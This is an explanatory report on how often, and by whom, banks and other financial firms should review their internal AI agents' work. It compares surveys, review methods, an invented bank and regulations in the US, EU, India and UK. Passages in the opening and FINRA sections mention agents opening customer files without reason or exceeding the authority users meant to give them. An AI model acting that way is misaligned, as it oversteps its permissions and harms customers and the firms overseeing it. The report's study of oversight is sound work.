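# How often, and by whom, financial institutions should review the work of their internal AI agents

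## AI agents inside financial firms and the ways people check their work

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and carries out a task over several steps, using software tools, without a person specifying each step. Banks, brokers, insurers and asset managers use internal agents to draft documents, reconcile accounts, sort alerts and occasionally move money. An internal agent's work goes first to the firm's own staff or systems, and customers see it later or never. People at the firm check this work because agents make mistakes, but nobody has settled how often they should check it or who should do the checking.

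### How an agent differs from older automation

Financial firms automated plenty of work before they had AI agents. A credit-scoring model takes a fixed set of facts about a borrower and returns a number. A script copies figures from one system to another by the same steps every night and stops if a file arrives in an unfamiliar format. A chatbot answers a message and waits for the next one.

An agent starts from a goal, such as clearing a £40 difference between two accounts. It might open the ledger, search the day's payment messages, find a bank charge that nobody recorded, draft the correcting entry and post it. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) describes the general process, in which the system breaks the goal into smaller tasks, chooses tools such as databases or other models, looks at the results and revises its approach.

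An AI agent is harder to check than a script or a scoring model. A programmer can read a script line by line, and a statistician can run a scoring model on ten thousand old loans before anyone relies on it. An agent may do the same task differently from one day to the next. It can also get the right result in the wrong way, for instance by posting the correct entry after opening customer files it had no reason to open.

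Definitions differ on how much independence an agent needs. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 post for the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, Greg Ruppert defined agents as systems that complete tasks "autonomously, without human intervention". Taken literally, that would exclude an agent that waits for a person's approval, though Ruppert adds that agents work under varying degrees of oversight. A definition based on planning and tool use is better suited to discussing review, because firms have to choose the amount of human intervention.

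In this report, an output is what an agent produces for someone to use, such as a memo or a recommendation. An action changes something outside the agent, such as a ledger entry or a payment. A bad memo does harm only once somebody relies on it, but a bad payment may do harm before anybody reads the log. *The Mills Review*, which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in July 2026, describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

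### How many firms use agents, and for what

In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national regulators, published draft guidance on AI. Reuters (2026) cited a figure in its coverage of the guidance that 52% of financial firms were actively using agents. The figure comes from the Cambridge survey, which 352 firms answered between October 2025 and January 2026. Firms rated their own use as very limited, exploring, piloting, scaling or transforming, and the Centre counted the last three as active adoption. The 52% therefore includes 29% that were running pilots and 23% that were scaling or transforming. Cambridge Judge Business School's own news item, *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), used the weaker word "experimenting".

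The sample leans towards small and young companies. Of the 352 firms, 203 were fintechs, and 37% had fewer than 50 employees. Firms volunteered to take part and reported on themselves. Among traditional institutions, 45% reported agents at the pilot stage or beyond, compared with 57% of fintechs. Most of that gap comes from firms still running pilots, since 23% of traditional institutions and 25% of fintechs had moved beyond that stage.

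A newer survey asked what the agents can do, which is more useful here. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the FCA, appeared on 26 October. It drew 196 firms, of which 105 completed the long version with the detailed questions on agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results for those 105:

- 80% had deployed agents, and another 14% planned to within a year.
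- 80% used agents to support decisions.
- 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules.
- 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions.
- 2% had agents with broad autonomy, which start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time.

The shares add up to well over 100%, so many firms evidently run several kinds of agent at once. No more than 9% used agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, or expected to within the year. The 46% bears more directly on review than the survey's headline figure of 2%, because it means nearly half of these firms already have agents that make changes within preset limits, and a person may well not see each change before it happens. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the results describe the firms that took part and not the whole sector. A few large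 firms also weigh heavily in the wider survey. Ten respondents accounted for 43% of all reported AI systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

The UK firms most often deployed general productivity and coding agents. Ruppert lists six types of agent that American brokers are beginning to explore, each with a different job: conversing with users and pulling data from several systems to answer them, writing and testing software, running routine fraud checks, watching trading and money-laundering alerts, carrying a business process across several systems, and executing trades. Executing trades would be a considerable step up for many wealth and advisory firms. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) notes that these firms had so far kept generative AI to jobs like summarising documents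 and looking up policies.

Infor.pl's *Agenci AI już pracują w bankach. Ludzie wciąż patrzą im na ręce* describes AI agents at two European banks. PKO Bank Polski runs an agent that reads customer letters, sorts them by subject and proposes how to handle each one, and the bank planned 30 more agents by the end of 2026. Lloyds Banking Group uses several cooperating agents to analyse suspected debit-card fraud. Over 90 days, the agents supported staff on more than 10,600 cases, or roughly 118 a day, and staff made every final decision.

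Claims about adoption deserve caution while the industry has no clear definition of an agent, as *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) warned. The Bank of England's technology chief counts 2,000 agents at an institution with 5,800 employees, according to Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services*. That count presumably includes small assistants that a stricter definition would exclude. The term "autonomy" is used just as loosely. CIO Dive reported a June 2026 finding by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. This seems impossible to reconcile with the 2% in the UK, unless one survey counted any unsupervised step as autonomy and the other counted only full autonomy.

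Börsianer's *Banken* (2026) reports that the Boston Consulting Group examined 26 systemically important banks and found that agents made up at most a tenth of all AI applications at 88% of them. The surveys are consistent with the view that most large firms have some agents, that agents remain a minor part of their AI, and that few firms let them act without limits.

### Five forms of review

A firm can arrange for people to look at an agent's work in five main ways. From the most frequent to the least, they are:

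1. Prior approval, which practitioners often call human-in-the-loop. Nothing takes effect until a person accepts it.
2. Supervisory monitoring, or human-on-the-loop. The agent acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene.
3. Exception review. A person sees only the items that a rule, a threshold or a monitoring system has flagged, such as payments above £10,000.
4. Sampled review. A person examines a selected share of the work, usually after the fact: 50 of yesterday's 1,000 alerts, say.
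5. Periodic review of the whole system. Every quarter or every year, a team goes through the agent's error record, its permissions and any changes to the underlying model.

Lloyds uses prior approval. The bank reports that its agents' recommendations were more than 90% accurate and that staff changed recommendations in 30% fewer cases. Staff may have made fewer changes because the agents improved or because they grew used to agreeing with them, and the figure alone is not enough to determine which.

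Supervisory monitoring only works if the person watching can stop the agent in time, and many banks seem unready for that. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that 42% of the banks in a survey of 300 banking leaders had no defined way to switch off an AI model that crossed its preset boundaries. SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI software, ran the survey with the research firm FT Longitude.

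Exception review relies on rules, so it finds only the kinds of errors that the rules' authors thought of. Reviewing a random sample can turn up errors that nobody anticipated, but it misses most individual mistakes, including expensive ones. Firms should often combine the two.

The Cambridge Centre asked 143 AI vendors for the most independent mode that their products allow. This was recommending only for 21% of vendors, acting with a person's approval for 29%, acting while a person can intervene for 26%, and full autonomy for 24%. Half of the vendors therefore sell products that can act without prior approval, and the firms that buy them decide whether to allow this.

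### Checking the item and checking the agent

The five forms of review examine two things, individual pieces of work and the agent itself. In prior approval, a person decides whether a particular memo or payment is right. In a periodic review, people assess whether the agent is fit for its job by looking at how often it errs, in which kinds of case, and whether it still has access to systems it no longer needs. Sampled review can do both, since a reviewer who corrects 50 items out of 1,000 also learns something about the other 950.

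A firm can do a lot of the first kind of checking and still neglect the second. Suppose ten loan officers each read 20 memos a day, and each officer corrects one memo in which the agent has left leases out of a company's debts. Every memo is now right, but no one has noticed that the agent makes the same mistake ten times a day, and the first careless officer to get such a memo will let the mistake through. Only someone who looks at the corrections together would find the pattern.

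Agents also change in ways that staff do not. The FSB's June draft suggested that firms might adapt their personnel controls to agents and treat them as "synthetic employees". *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the final version, in October, dropped the comparison. The FSB warned instead that agents do not reason like humans, and that their actions and capabilities can shift when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. A manager who has checked a new employee's work for six months can reasonably start checking less. Six months of good work by an agent is weaker evidence of how it will perform next if someone has since replaced its underlying model.

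UK firms appear weaker on monitoring and review. In the Bank of England and FCA survey, 94% of full respondents had firmwide AI policies or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic system reviews.

### The controls that banks already have

Banks had ways of checking people's work before AI. Under the maker-checker rule, also known as the four-eyes principle, one person prepares a transaction and another approves it. For example, a clerk enters a payment, a colleague with separate login details compares it with the invoice, and the software sends the money only after the colleague approves. The rule guards against mistakes, and also against fraud because a thief would need an accomplice. For both protections to work, the checker must be independent of the maker and actually examine the transaction.

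An agent can prepare a payment for a person to release under the rule that keeps those two jobs separate, but an agent that does both breaks the rule. Adding a second agent as the checker formally satisfies it, but if both agents run on the same model, they may well misread the same invoice in the same way.

The three lines of defence divide control work across the whole firm. The first line is the business that takes the risk, such as the lending department. The second line, made up of the risk and compliance functions, challenges what the business does. The third, internal audit, examines whether the other two are doing their jobs. The first line normally handles prior approval, because it has enough people and they know the cases. The second line is already a bottleneck in places. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that second-line functions approach AI with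 a caution that may delay its deployment, partly because they lack people with AI expertise. Several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits, and participants also questioned how well keeping a human in the loop will work as the use of agents grows.

### An invented bank

Tarnbrook Bank, an invented example for comparing the choices, runs four internal agents. All the figures for it are also invented.

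| Agent | Items a day | What an error costs | Can the bank undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts internal credit memos | 200 | Nothing if the lending officer notices; otherwise possibly a large part of a £500,000 loan | Yes, until the bank signs the loan |
| Resolves account mismatches | 5,000 | About £40 and a few minutes of staff time | Yes, with a reversing entry |
| Closes or escalates money-laundering alerts | 1,000 | A needless escalation wastes an hour of an investigator's time; a wrong closure lets criminal money through unreported | The escalation, yes; the closure only in part, since staff can reopen the alert but the money has usually gone |
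| Releases supplier payments | 300 | Up to the whole payment, £8,000 on average | Only if the recipient cooperates or the receiving bank acts in time |

The mismatch agent handles about 77% of the items and does the least harm per error, but repeated mistakes can add up. If it mishandled 2% of its cases in the same way, the ledger would gain 100 wrong entries a day. The payment agent moves £2.4 million a day, but its errors are usually noticed because a supplier who has not been paid will phone. Nobody phones about a wrongly closed alert, so the bank may never learn of it, or may learn of it years later from the police or a supervisor.

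Together the four agents produce 6,500 items a day. Checking each for three minutes would take 325 hours, a full day's work for about 43 people. Tarnbrook therefore has to decide how often people should review each agent's work and who should do it. There are three main positions on how often. The first is that a person should approve every consequential output or action before it takes effect. The second is that people should review work more often when an error could do more harm or would be harder to undo. The third is that automatic limits should contain the agents, with people reviewing only the exceptions.

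## What existing rules say about how often to review and who must do it

Tarnbrook's managers would find very little in existing rules about how often to review an internal agent's work. The main American, European, Indian and British texts contain a few numbers about review, such as an annual inspection of certain offices, but none for how many of an agent's memos, alerts or payments a person has to check. The texts are much more specific about who should do the checking.

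The rules also differ in force. A firm that breaks a binding rule can face a fine or lose its licence. Guidance describes what a supervisor regards as good practice, and a firm with a sensible alternative can depart from it. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a supervisor can still criticise a bank for operating unsafely when no guidance covers the system that caused the trouble.

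### American brokers

FINRA's Rule 3110 applies to all FINRA members, including nearly every US broker-dealer that serves the public. It requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's other rules. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA (2025) describes its rules as technologically neutral, so they still apply when a broker-dealer gives work to an AI agent.

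The rule requires a firm to assign every registered employee to a supervisor. A registered principal, someone who has qualified through FINRA's exams to supervise others, must review the firm's securities transactions and document the review in writing. Supervisors generally may not supervise their own work. They can delegate reading emails and letters to someone more junior, but they remain responsible for it.

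Rule 3110 has long required firms to inspect supervisory offices at least once a year and most other branches at least every three years. It sets no such schedule for reviewing transactions. The rule's supplementary material lets a firm skip the detailed review of each trade if it has a sound risk-based method for finding the trades most likely to break the rules. A broker whose agent prepares 2,000 trade allocations a day could therefore probably comply by having a principal look closely at some of them. The firm would have to decide how many to review, whether 20 or 500, and justify that number.

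Rule 3110 fits AI agents awkwardly because it is mostly about supervising people, and an agent is not a registered employee with a supervisor. The firm supervises whoever uses or runs the agent, so it has to work out whose mistake it is when the agent gets an allocation wrong.

FINRA's oversight report has a page on agents that mainly lists things for firms to consider. The risks it lists include agents "acting autonomously without human validation and approval", agents that exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and chains of steps that nobody can trace afterwards. FINRA suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, how to monitor an agent's access to systems, and how to track and restrict its actions. The word "where" implies that a firm might require approval at some steps and not at others.

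For generative AI in general, FINRA also mentions storing logs of prompts and outputs, recording which version of a model was in use and when, and having people review outputs, with "regular checks for errors or bias". "Regular" could mean hourly or quarterly. Version records help a reviewer who finds a cluster of errors in March check whether they began with an update in February. FINRA states that the report creates no new legal requirements and that firms need not adopt its practices unless an existing rule already requires them.

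### American banks, and an annual review that disappeared

Banks answer to different supervisors, and the texts closest to the subject concern model risk, the risk that a bank loses money or treats customers badly because a model is wrong or somebody uses a sound model for the wrong job. The main defence is validation, where people who did not build the model test whether it works.

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance known among bankers by the Fed's label, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. SR 11-7 called on banks to review each model at least once a year, and more often where warranted, to decide whether the model was working as intended and whether the existing validation was still enough. The review could lead to a new validation or confirm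 the old one.

Under SR 11-7, validators were also to be independent of the people who built or used the model. They needed the technical knowledge to find its weaknesses and enough standing in the bank that somebody would act on what they found. The guidance called review by such people "effective challenge".

Some banks seem to have read the annual review as an annual validation, which is much more work. In October 2025 the OCC corrected this reading for community banks, which are small local lenders with few specialists. According to FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*, these banks do not have to validate their models every year, and examiners will not criticise a bank for its validation frequency alone if that frequency suits the bank's risks. The correction concerns how often a small bank tests a whole model, and does not permit the bank to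 stop checking what a system produces from day to day.

In April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a new text, issued as SR 26-2 by the Fed and Bulletin 2026-13 by the OCC. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance contains no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with it. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In its covering letter, the Fed adds that practices appropriately vary with a bank's risks and use of models.

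The new guidance seems to have dropped the annual default. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* explains that the timing and scope of validation may now vary with a model's risk. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website, quotes the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell as concluding that the guidance "eliminates mandatory annual validation cadences and detailed independence mechanisms". The phrase "mandatory annual validation" is a little strong, since SR 11-7 was never binding and called for an annual review, not an annual validation. The change on independence may matter more, because if the new text has less detail on it, banks have lost some of the clearest official advice on who should check a model.

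None of this applies directly to agents. The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the new guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". Even without that exclusion, the guidance might not have covered many agents, because it defines a model as something that turns data into quantitative estimates. An agent that drafts a memo or closes an alert does not obviously do that.

The exclusion can apply to only part of a task. Suppose Tarnbrook were an American bank and its credit memo agent called a statistical model for the borrower's probability of default, then wrote a four-page memo based on the result. The statistical model would be in scope but the agent would not, even though the agent chose which figures to give the model and how to describe the result to the lending officer.

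Banks still have to control their AI agents even though the guidance excludes such systems. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* (2026), a vendor's blog post, quotes the agencies as expecting a bank's own risk management to determine the controls for any system the guidance leaves out. KPMG notes that supervisors can still act when weak risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. In October 2026 Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), citing unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters, reported that the three agencies were asking banks how they monitor and approve agents' actions, whether people remain involved in key decisions, and how they would shut an agent down. In November the OCC (2026) issued a framework for examiners that does cover agents, though Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative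 and Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that it creates no new requirements.

In April the agencies also promised to issue a request for information (a formal call for public comment) "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including agents. They had not issued it when Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) discussed it in May, and they do not appear to have done so by early December. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC separately asked for comments on how it examines banks' information technology. That request mentions agentic AI as one of several emerging technologies, but it does not fulfil the April promise because it comes from one agency and is about technology examinations.

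### The European Union

The AI Act is binding law and has the most developed provisions on human oversight of any text discussed here, but they apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk.

Article 14 is mostly about design. It requires the provider, meaning whoever develops the system and puts it on the market or into service, to build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer with too little checking. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A bank that builds a high-risk agent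 for its own use will usually be both provider and deployer.

Article 26 requires reviewers to have authority, so a junior analyst who can flag a doubtful credit decision but cannot stop it would presumably not qualify, however well trained.

Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight commensurate with the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The Act sets a number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. Under Article 13, the provider's instructions must include any necessary maintenance and how often to do it, and Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system on the basis of the instructions. A financial institution satisfies this monitoring duty by complying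 with the governance rules in EU financial services legislation.

Most internal agents fall outside these provisions because the Act's list of high-risk financial uses is short. It covers systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or give them a credit score, except systems for detecting financial fraud. It also covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. If Tarnbrook operated in the EU, its agents for account mismatches, money-laundering alerts and supplier payments would probably not be high-risk. The credit memo agent would not be high-risk when used for loans to companies, but it probably would be for loans to individuals. The Act exempts systems that only do preparatory work, but not those that profile people, and assessing a person's credit normally involves profiling.

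The employment part of the list does include systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance, which banks could easily overlook. If a bank used an agent to rank its human reviewers by how many errors they caught, that agent could be high-risk even though the agent whose work they reviewed was not.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, which include credit and insurance, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery. Articles 14 and 26 therefore will not bind even a European bank's consumer credit agents until December 2027.

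### India

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) wrote at length about AI, which was as new to it as to the American agencies. It released draft guidance in June 2026 and asked for comments by 24 July, according to its notice (RBI, 2026). The draft, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), covers banks and many other lenders and treats AI as a kind of model that needs extra care.

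Under the draft, each institution sorts its models into risk tiers and reviews every model's tier at least once a year. The tier guides how often and how intensively the institution validates the model. For AI models, the institution must also consider how much autonomy it gives the model's output in decisions. An agent that only drafts letters could move up a tier when the bank lets it send them, even if the underlying model hasn't changed. The RBI also warned against letting one factor offset another. Tarnbrook's payment agent may do a simple job, but it moves £2.4 million a day, so its simplicity should not lower its tier.

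The RBI's draft calls for validation before and after deployment, after a modification, in response to triggers, and periodically, at an interval each institution sets in its own framework. The triggers are arguably the most useful of these for agents. If a supplier replaces the underlying model in February and the annual review is in November, a bank that relied only on that review would use an untested system for nine months.

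Under the draft's passages on human oversight, institutions should have people in or on the loop, or some other form of human control, and a way to override or switch off the model. People should periodically review its outputs and decisions for anomalies. They need enough expertise to challenge the model, and the institution has to take account of automation bias, over-reliance and "decision fatigue", the decline in judgement that comes from making one decision after another. The draft contains no remedy for fatigue, such as a cap on how many items one person reviews in a day. Institutions should also review the oversight itself, including overrides, incidents and near misses, which few other texts call for.

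For models that nobody can fully explain, the RBI proposed frequent validation, continuous monitoring and ways to verify outputs before use. Read literally, the last of these comes close to requiring prior approval for many generative agents' outputs, though an institution might argue that an automatic check also counts as verification.

The RBI's final guidance, published on 3 December 2026, is looser than the draft. Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility* reports that the guidance sets no deadline for implementation and lets institutions deploy a model before validating it in exceptional circumstances. It keeps the draft's provisions on regular reviews of outputs and the ability to shut a model down. But the RBI strengthened the parts on agents. According to Kumari (2026), in *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI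 safeguards*, it added requirements, including human oversight and verification of outputs, for AI that can generate content, use tools by itself or carry out actions. A senior management committee now oversees the approval of high-risk models, a job that the draft gave to a committee of the board.

### The United Kingdom

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, published its model risk principles as supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023, and they took effect a year later. A supervisory statement sets out what the PRA expects and is not itself a rule, but the PRA can enforce the rules behind it. SS1/23 applies to banks that have permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements, so it might not apply to a smaller bank like Tarnbrook.

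The PRA's definition of a model is wider than the new American one. It includes methods whose inputs and outputs are qualitative, and the PRA wrote it with AI in mind. A British bank would therefore have trouble arguing that an agent is not a model just because it produces words.

Under SS1/23, banks should put their models into tiers and revalidate them at intervals that fit the tier, but it doesn't specify the intervals. Validators must be independent of the model's developers and have the skills to challenge them. A named senior manager takes overall responsibility for the framework.

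The principles predate the spread of agents, and they suit periodic review of a whole system much better than checking its daily work. A bank could revalidate an agent every year, as its tier requires, without ever deciding how many of each day's alerts a person should reopen. UK authorities discussed agents in 2026, notably in the FCA's *Mills Review* and the Bank of England's summary of its AI roundtables, but neither is binding.

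### Did regulators leave the numbers out on purpose?

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) deliberately left out uniform standards on human oversight, validation and shutdown mechanisms. Respondents to its draft guidance had asked for them, but Mint reports that the RBI declined on the grounds that institutions need the flexibility to adapt the guidance to their own businesses, models and risks.

The American agencies also deliberately removed the annual review of conventional models from their guidance after fifteen years. They gave a fuller reason in a related area, when they proposed replacing the 2023 guidance on how banks manage outside suppliers. According to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026), the agencies found that banks often read the 2023 text as prescriptive, and that some applied heightened oversight to every supplier regardless of risk.

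The same thing could easily happen with agents. If a rule required people to review 5% of every agent's work, Tarnbrook would check 325 items a day, 250 of them account mismatches. It would check 15 payments and leave the other 285 unreviewed. Tarnbrook would comply with the rule while spending most of its reviewers' time on the agent that does the least harm per error.

The other argument for leaving numbers out is that AI is changing too fast. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, says regulators have signalled that the pace of generative and agentic AI makes definitive guidance impractical, but insists that banks still have to face the risks. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, is less worried and argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already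 have tools for making sure these systems operate safely.

For agents in American banks, however, "gap" seems the right word. The agencies left agents out of SR 26-2 because the technology was new, not because they had decided that flexibility works best for agents. They also promised to ask for information, which suggests they had not made up their minds. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) criticizes the omission for leaving agentic AI "for bankers to sort out themselves". State attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026).

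SR 26-2 gives banks neither a fixed interval for reviewing AI agents nor principles for choosing one. The critics have a good point, and the missing principles matter more than the missing interval. Banks have no fixed interval for conventional credit models either, but they do have official principles for choosing one. Two American banks could run the same payment agent, one with a person approving every payment and the other with a quarterly sample of 50, and the guidance would offer no basis for judging which approach was wrong.

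Supervisors could reject a uniform percentage and still set a minimum frequency for reviews. FINRA's inspection cycles and the RBI's annual review of tiers both set a minimum frequency for reviewing the whole of something and let the firm decide how closely to examine the parts. A supervisor could do the same for agents by requiring a full review at least once a year and after any material change, while leaving the daily sample to the bank. Banks might then treat the minimum as the norm, as some seem to have done with SR 11-7. That is a real risk, but it looks smaller than the risk of having no minimum for systems that can change several times a year.

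### The texts side by side

| Instrument | Legal force | Frequency of review | The reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 3110 (US) | Binding on member firms | Yearly or three-yearly inspections of offices; risk-based review of transactions; no number for agents | A registered principal for transactions; generally no one supervises their own work |
| FINRA's 2026 oversight report (US) | Creates no new requirements | "Regular checks" of generative AI outputs | A human in the loop, at points that the firm chooses |
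| SR 11-7 (US, 2011 to April 2026) | Guidance, now withdrawn | Review of each model at least once a year | Independent of developers and users, with expertise and influence |
| OCC statement for community banks (US, October 2025) | Clarification of guidance | No annual validation required | Not its subject |
| SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13 (US) | Guidance without enforceable standards | Varies with the model's risk; excludes generative and agentic AI | Each bank sets its own controls for agents |
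| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (EU) | Binding for high-risk uses; credit and insurance from December 2027 | Commensurate with risk, autonomy and context | People with competence, training, authority and support |
| RBI draft (India, June 2026) | Draft guidance, now replaced | Risk tiers at least once a year; validation and output review "periodic" | Expert enough to challenge and override; institutions must consider bias and fatigue |
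| RBI final guidance (India, December 2026) | Guidance with no deadline | Regular review of outputs; no uniform standard | Human oversight of AI, with measures against blind reliance |
| PRA SS1/23 (UK) | Supervisory expectations for banks with approved internal models | Revalidation at intervals that fit the model's tier | Validators independent of developers; a senior manager responsible for the framework |

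## The case for human approval of every consequential output

Regulators mostly let firms decide how often to review, so a bank could adopt the simplest rule and require a person to approve every consequential output before it takes effect. An agent may gather the facts, draft the memo or set up the payment, but a person makes the decision, as under the maker-checker rule.

### Who holds this view

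The fullest statement of this case is Sardine's *The Agentic Oversight Framework*, a white paper on agents that check new customers' identities and screen people against sanctions lists. Its core principle is that agents should be subject to "full human oversight and decision-making". Sardine sells these agents, so it has a commercial reason to reassure compliance departments, and the paper's performance figures come from testing with Sardine's own clients.

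Some bankers whose institutions do not sell agents hold a similar view. Osman Saçarçelik, who heads Commerzbank's global standards on money laundering, said in an interview for *AI governance in AML compliance* (Ifrim, 2026) that generative AI is realistically suited to preparatory work such as research and drafting, with experts verifying the outputs and remaining accountable for the decisions. The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*, which covers a McKinsey report, quotes Hans-Georg Beyer, the bank's chief credit risk officer, as saying that "all judgments remain with our team". Deutsche Bank is developing an agent called Aggie to help interpret policies faster and draft process guides, while people keep formal responsibility for compliance, according to the German trade article *Fintech Agenten*.

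These bankers are mostly talking about compliance, where mistakes are serious. They probably wouldn't want a person to approve every £40 ledger correction, and Saçarçelik himself calls for a risk-based approach to compliance.

Supervisors seem less insistent on human approval of every consequential output than they are reputed to be. None of the rules and guidance described above goes as far as KPMG's claim that regulators "simply won't accept AI as the final actor on a case disposition" (the decision to close or escalate a financial-crime case), though the RBI's draft came close for models that nobody can fully explain. According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), the FSB recommends in its final guidance of October 2026 that firms define the conditions under which an agent must seek approval, which implies that the agent can otherwise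 proceed without it. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB consider overall accountability more important than a human in the loop.

### What approval achieves

The best argument for prior approval is that it can stop an error before it does harm. This matters most when the bank can't undo the result, as with Tarnbrook's supplier payments and wrongly closed alerts.

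Sardine's own results contain some evidence for this, although Sardine presents them as evidence of how good the agent is. At one client, a compliance officer checked all of the agent's recommendations on new customers and agreed with every acceptance but only 90% of the refusals. About one refusal in ten was wrong in the officer's view, and without approval the client would have turned those customers away. Sardine concludes from the full agreement on acceptances that the agent let in no bad actors, but this agreement shows only that an officer checking the agent's work found nothing to object to.

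Existing reviews may also serve purposes that nobody documented. Deloitte's *AI Operating Models in Banking* calls such friction "load-bearing" and gives the hypothetical example of a bank that automates a process and drops a compliance review that used to catch bad data from an outside supplier. The new process works as designed but lets the bad data through.

Another argument is that approval makes responsibility clear. If a supervisor asks who decided to close an alert, the bank can name a person. But this argument is weaker than it looks, because a bank can make a senior manager answerable for an agent without having anyone approve each item. And an analyst who approved 240 alerts that day is responsible for this one only in a limited sense, especially if the bank set the pace.

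Approval also produces a record. Saçarçelik says that supervisors increasingly ask how a bank reached an outcome and where in the process humans oversaw it. A log of the agent's steps would show part of this even without a reviewer, but only approval adds a person's judgement on every case. The bank can then calculate how often its staff disagree with the agent, and on which kinds of case. Sardine measures accuracy by treating the reviewer's answer as correct, which works only if reviewers notice errors.

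### One approval, step by step

Suppose a florist who banks with Tarnbrook normally deposits about £2,000 in cash a week, and then deposits £9,400 in three days in March. The bank's monitoring software raises an alert. Sardine recommends that an agent first prove itself on old cases and then run in "shadow mode", where it works alongside compliance officers before going live. Once the agent is live, the approval might go as follows:

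1. The agent collects the florist's customer file, a year of transactions and any matches on sanctions lists or in the news. It recommends closing the alert.
2. It attaches its evidence. Sardine's version has a short explanation, links to the supporting data and a summary of the path the agent took. Here the explanation is that Mother's Day fell that week and that the florist deposited £8,900 in the same week last year, with a link to those deposits.
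3. The reviewer opens the links to see whether the deposits are real and belong to this customer. She then looks for anything the agent left out, such as a £9,000 transfer abroad the following day.
4. The reviewer decides what to do.
5. The software carries out her decision and records it.

At the fourth step, the reviewer needs to be able to accept the recommendation, amend it (for example, by closing the alert but correcting the reasons in the file), or reject it and send the case to an investigator. Sardine describes accepting, rejecting and investigating further, but a bank should also let her stop the agent. If the linked deposits turn out to belong to a different florist, the agent may be mixing up customers in other cases too, and rejecting this one recommendation would leave those mistakes in the queue for her colleagues.

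Sardine suggests logging every screen the agent opened, any other models it consulted, its reasons, and the reviewer's name, decision, comments and time of decision. It would also be useful to log the agent's version, as FINRA suggests, and how long the reviewer had the case open. An examiner who saw 400 approvals of eight seconds each would have good reason to question whether the cases had been reviewed properly.

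### What it costs

Tarnbrook gets 1,000 alerts a day. At six minutes each, approval takes 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours, which is 12.5 full-time reviewers on eight-hour days. The time per alert changes the figure a great deal:

| Time per alert | Hours a day | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 100 | 12.5 |
| 2 minutes | 33.3 | 4.2 |
| 30 seconds | 8.3 | 1 |

These numbers are based on people reviewing alerts for eight hours a day without a break. If each person has six productive hours a day, six-minute reviews would require nearly 17 people.

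Cutting each review from six minutes to two saves eight salaries, so managers will be tempted to do it. At a normal reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a reviewer with two minutes can read a 250-word summary and open one or two links. With thirty seconds, she can read only about half the summary. Two minutes is enough to tell whether the agent's explanation makes sense, but not to go through a year of transactions for facts it omits, and such omissions are hard to notice in a fluent summary.

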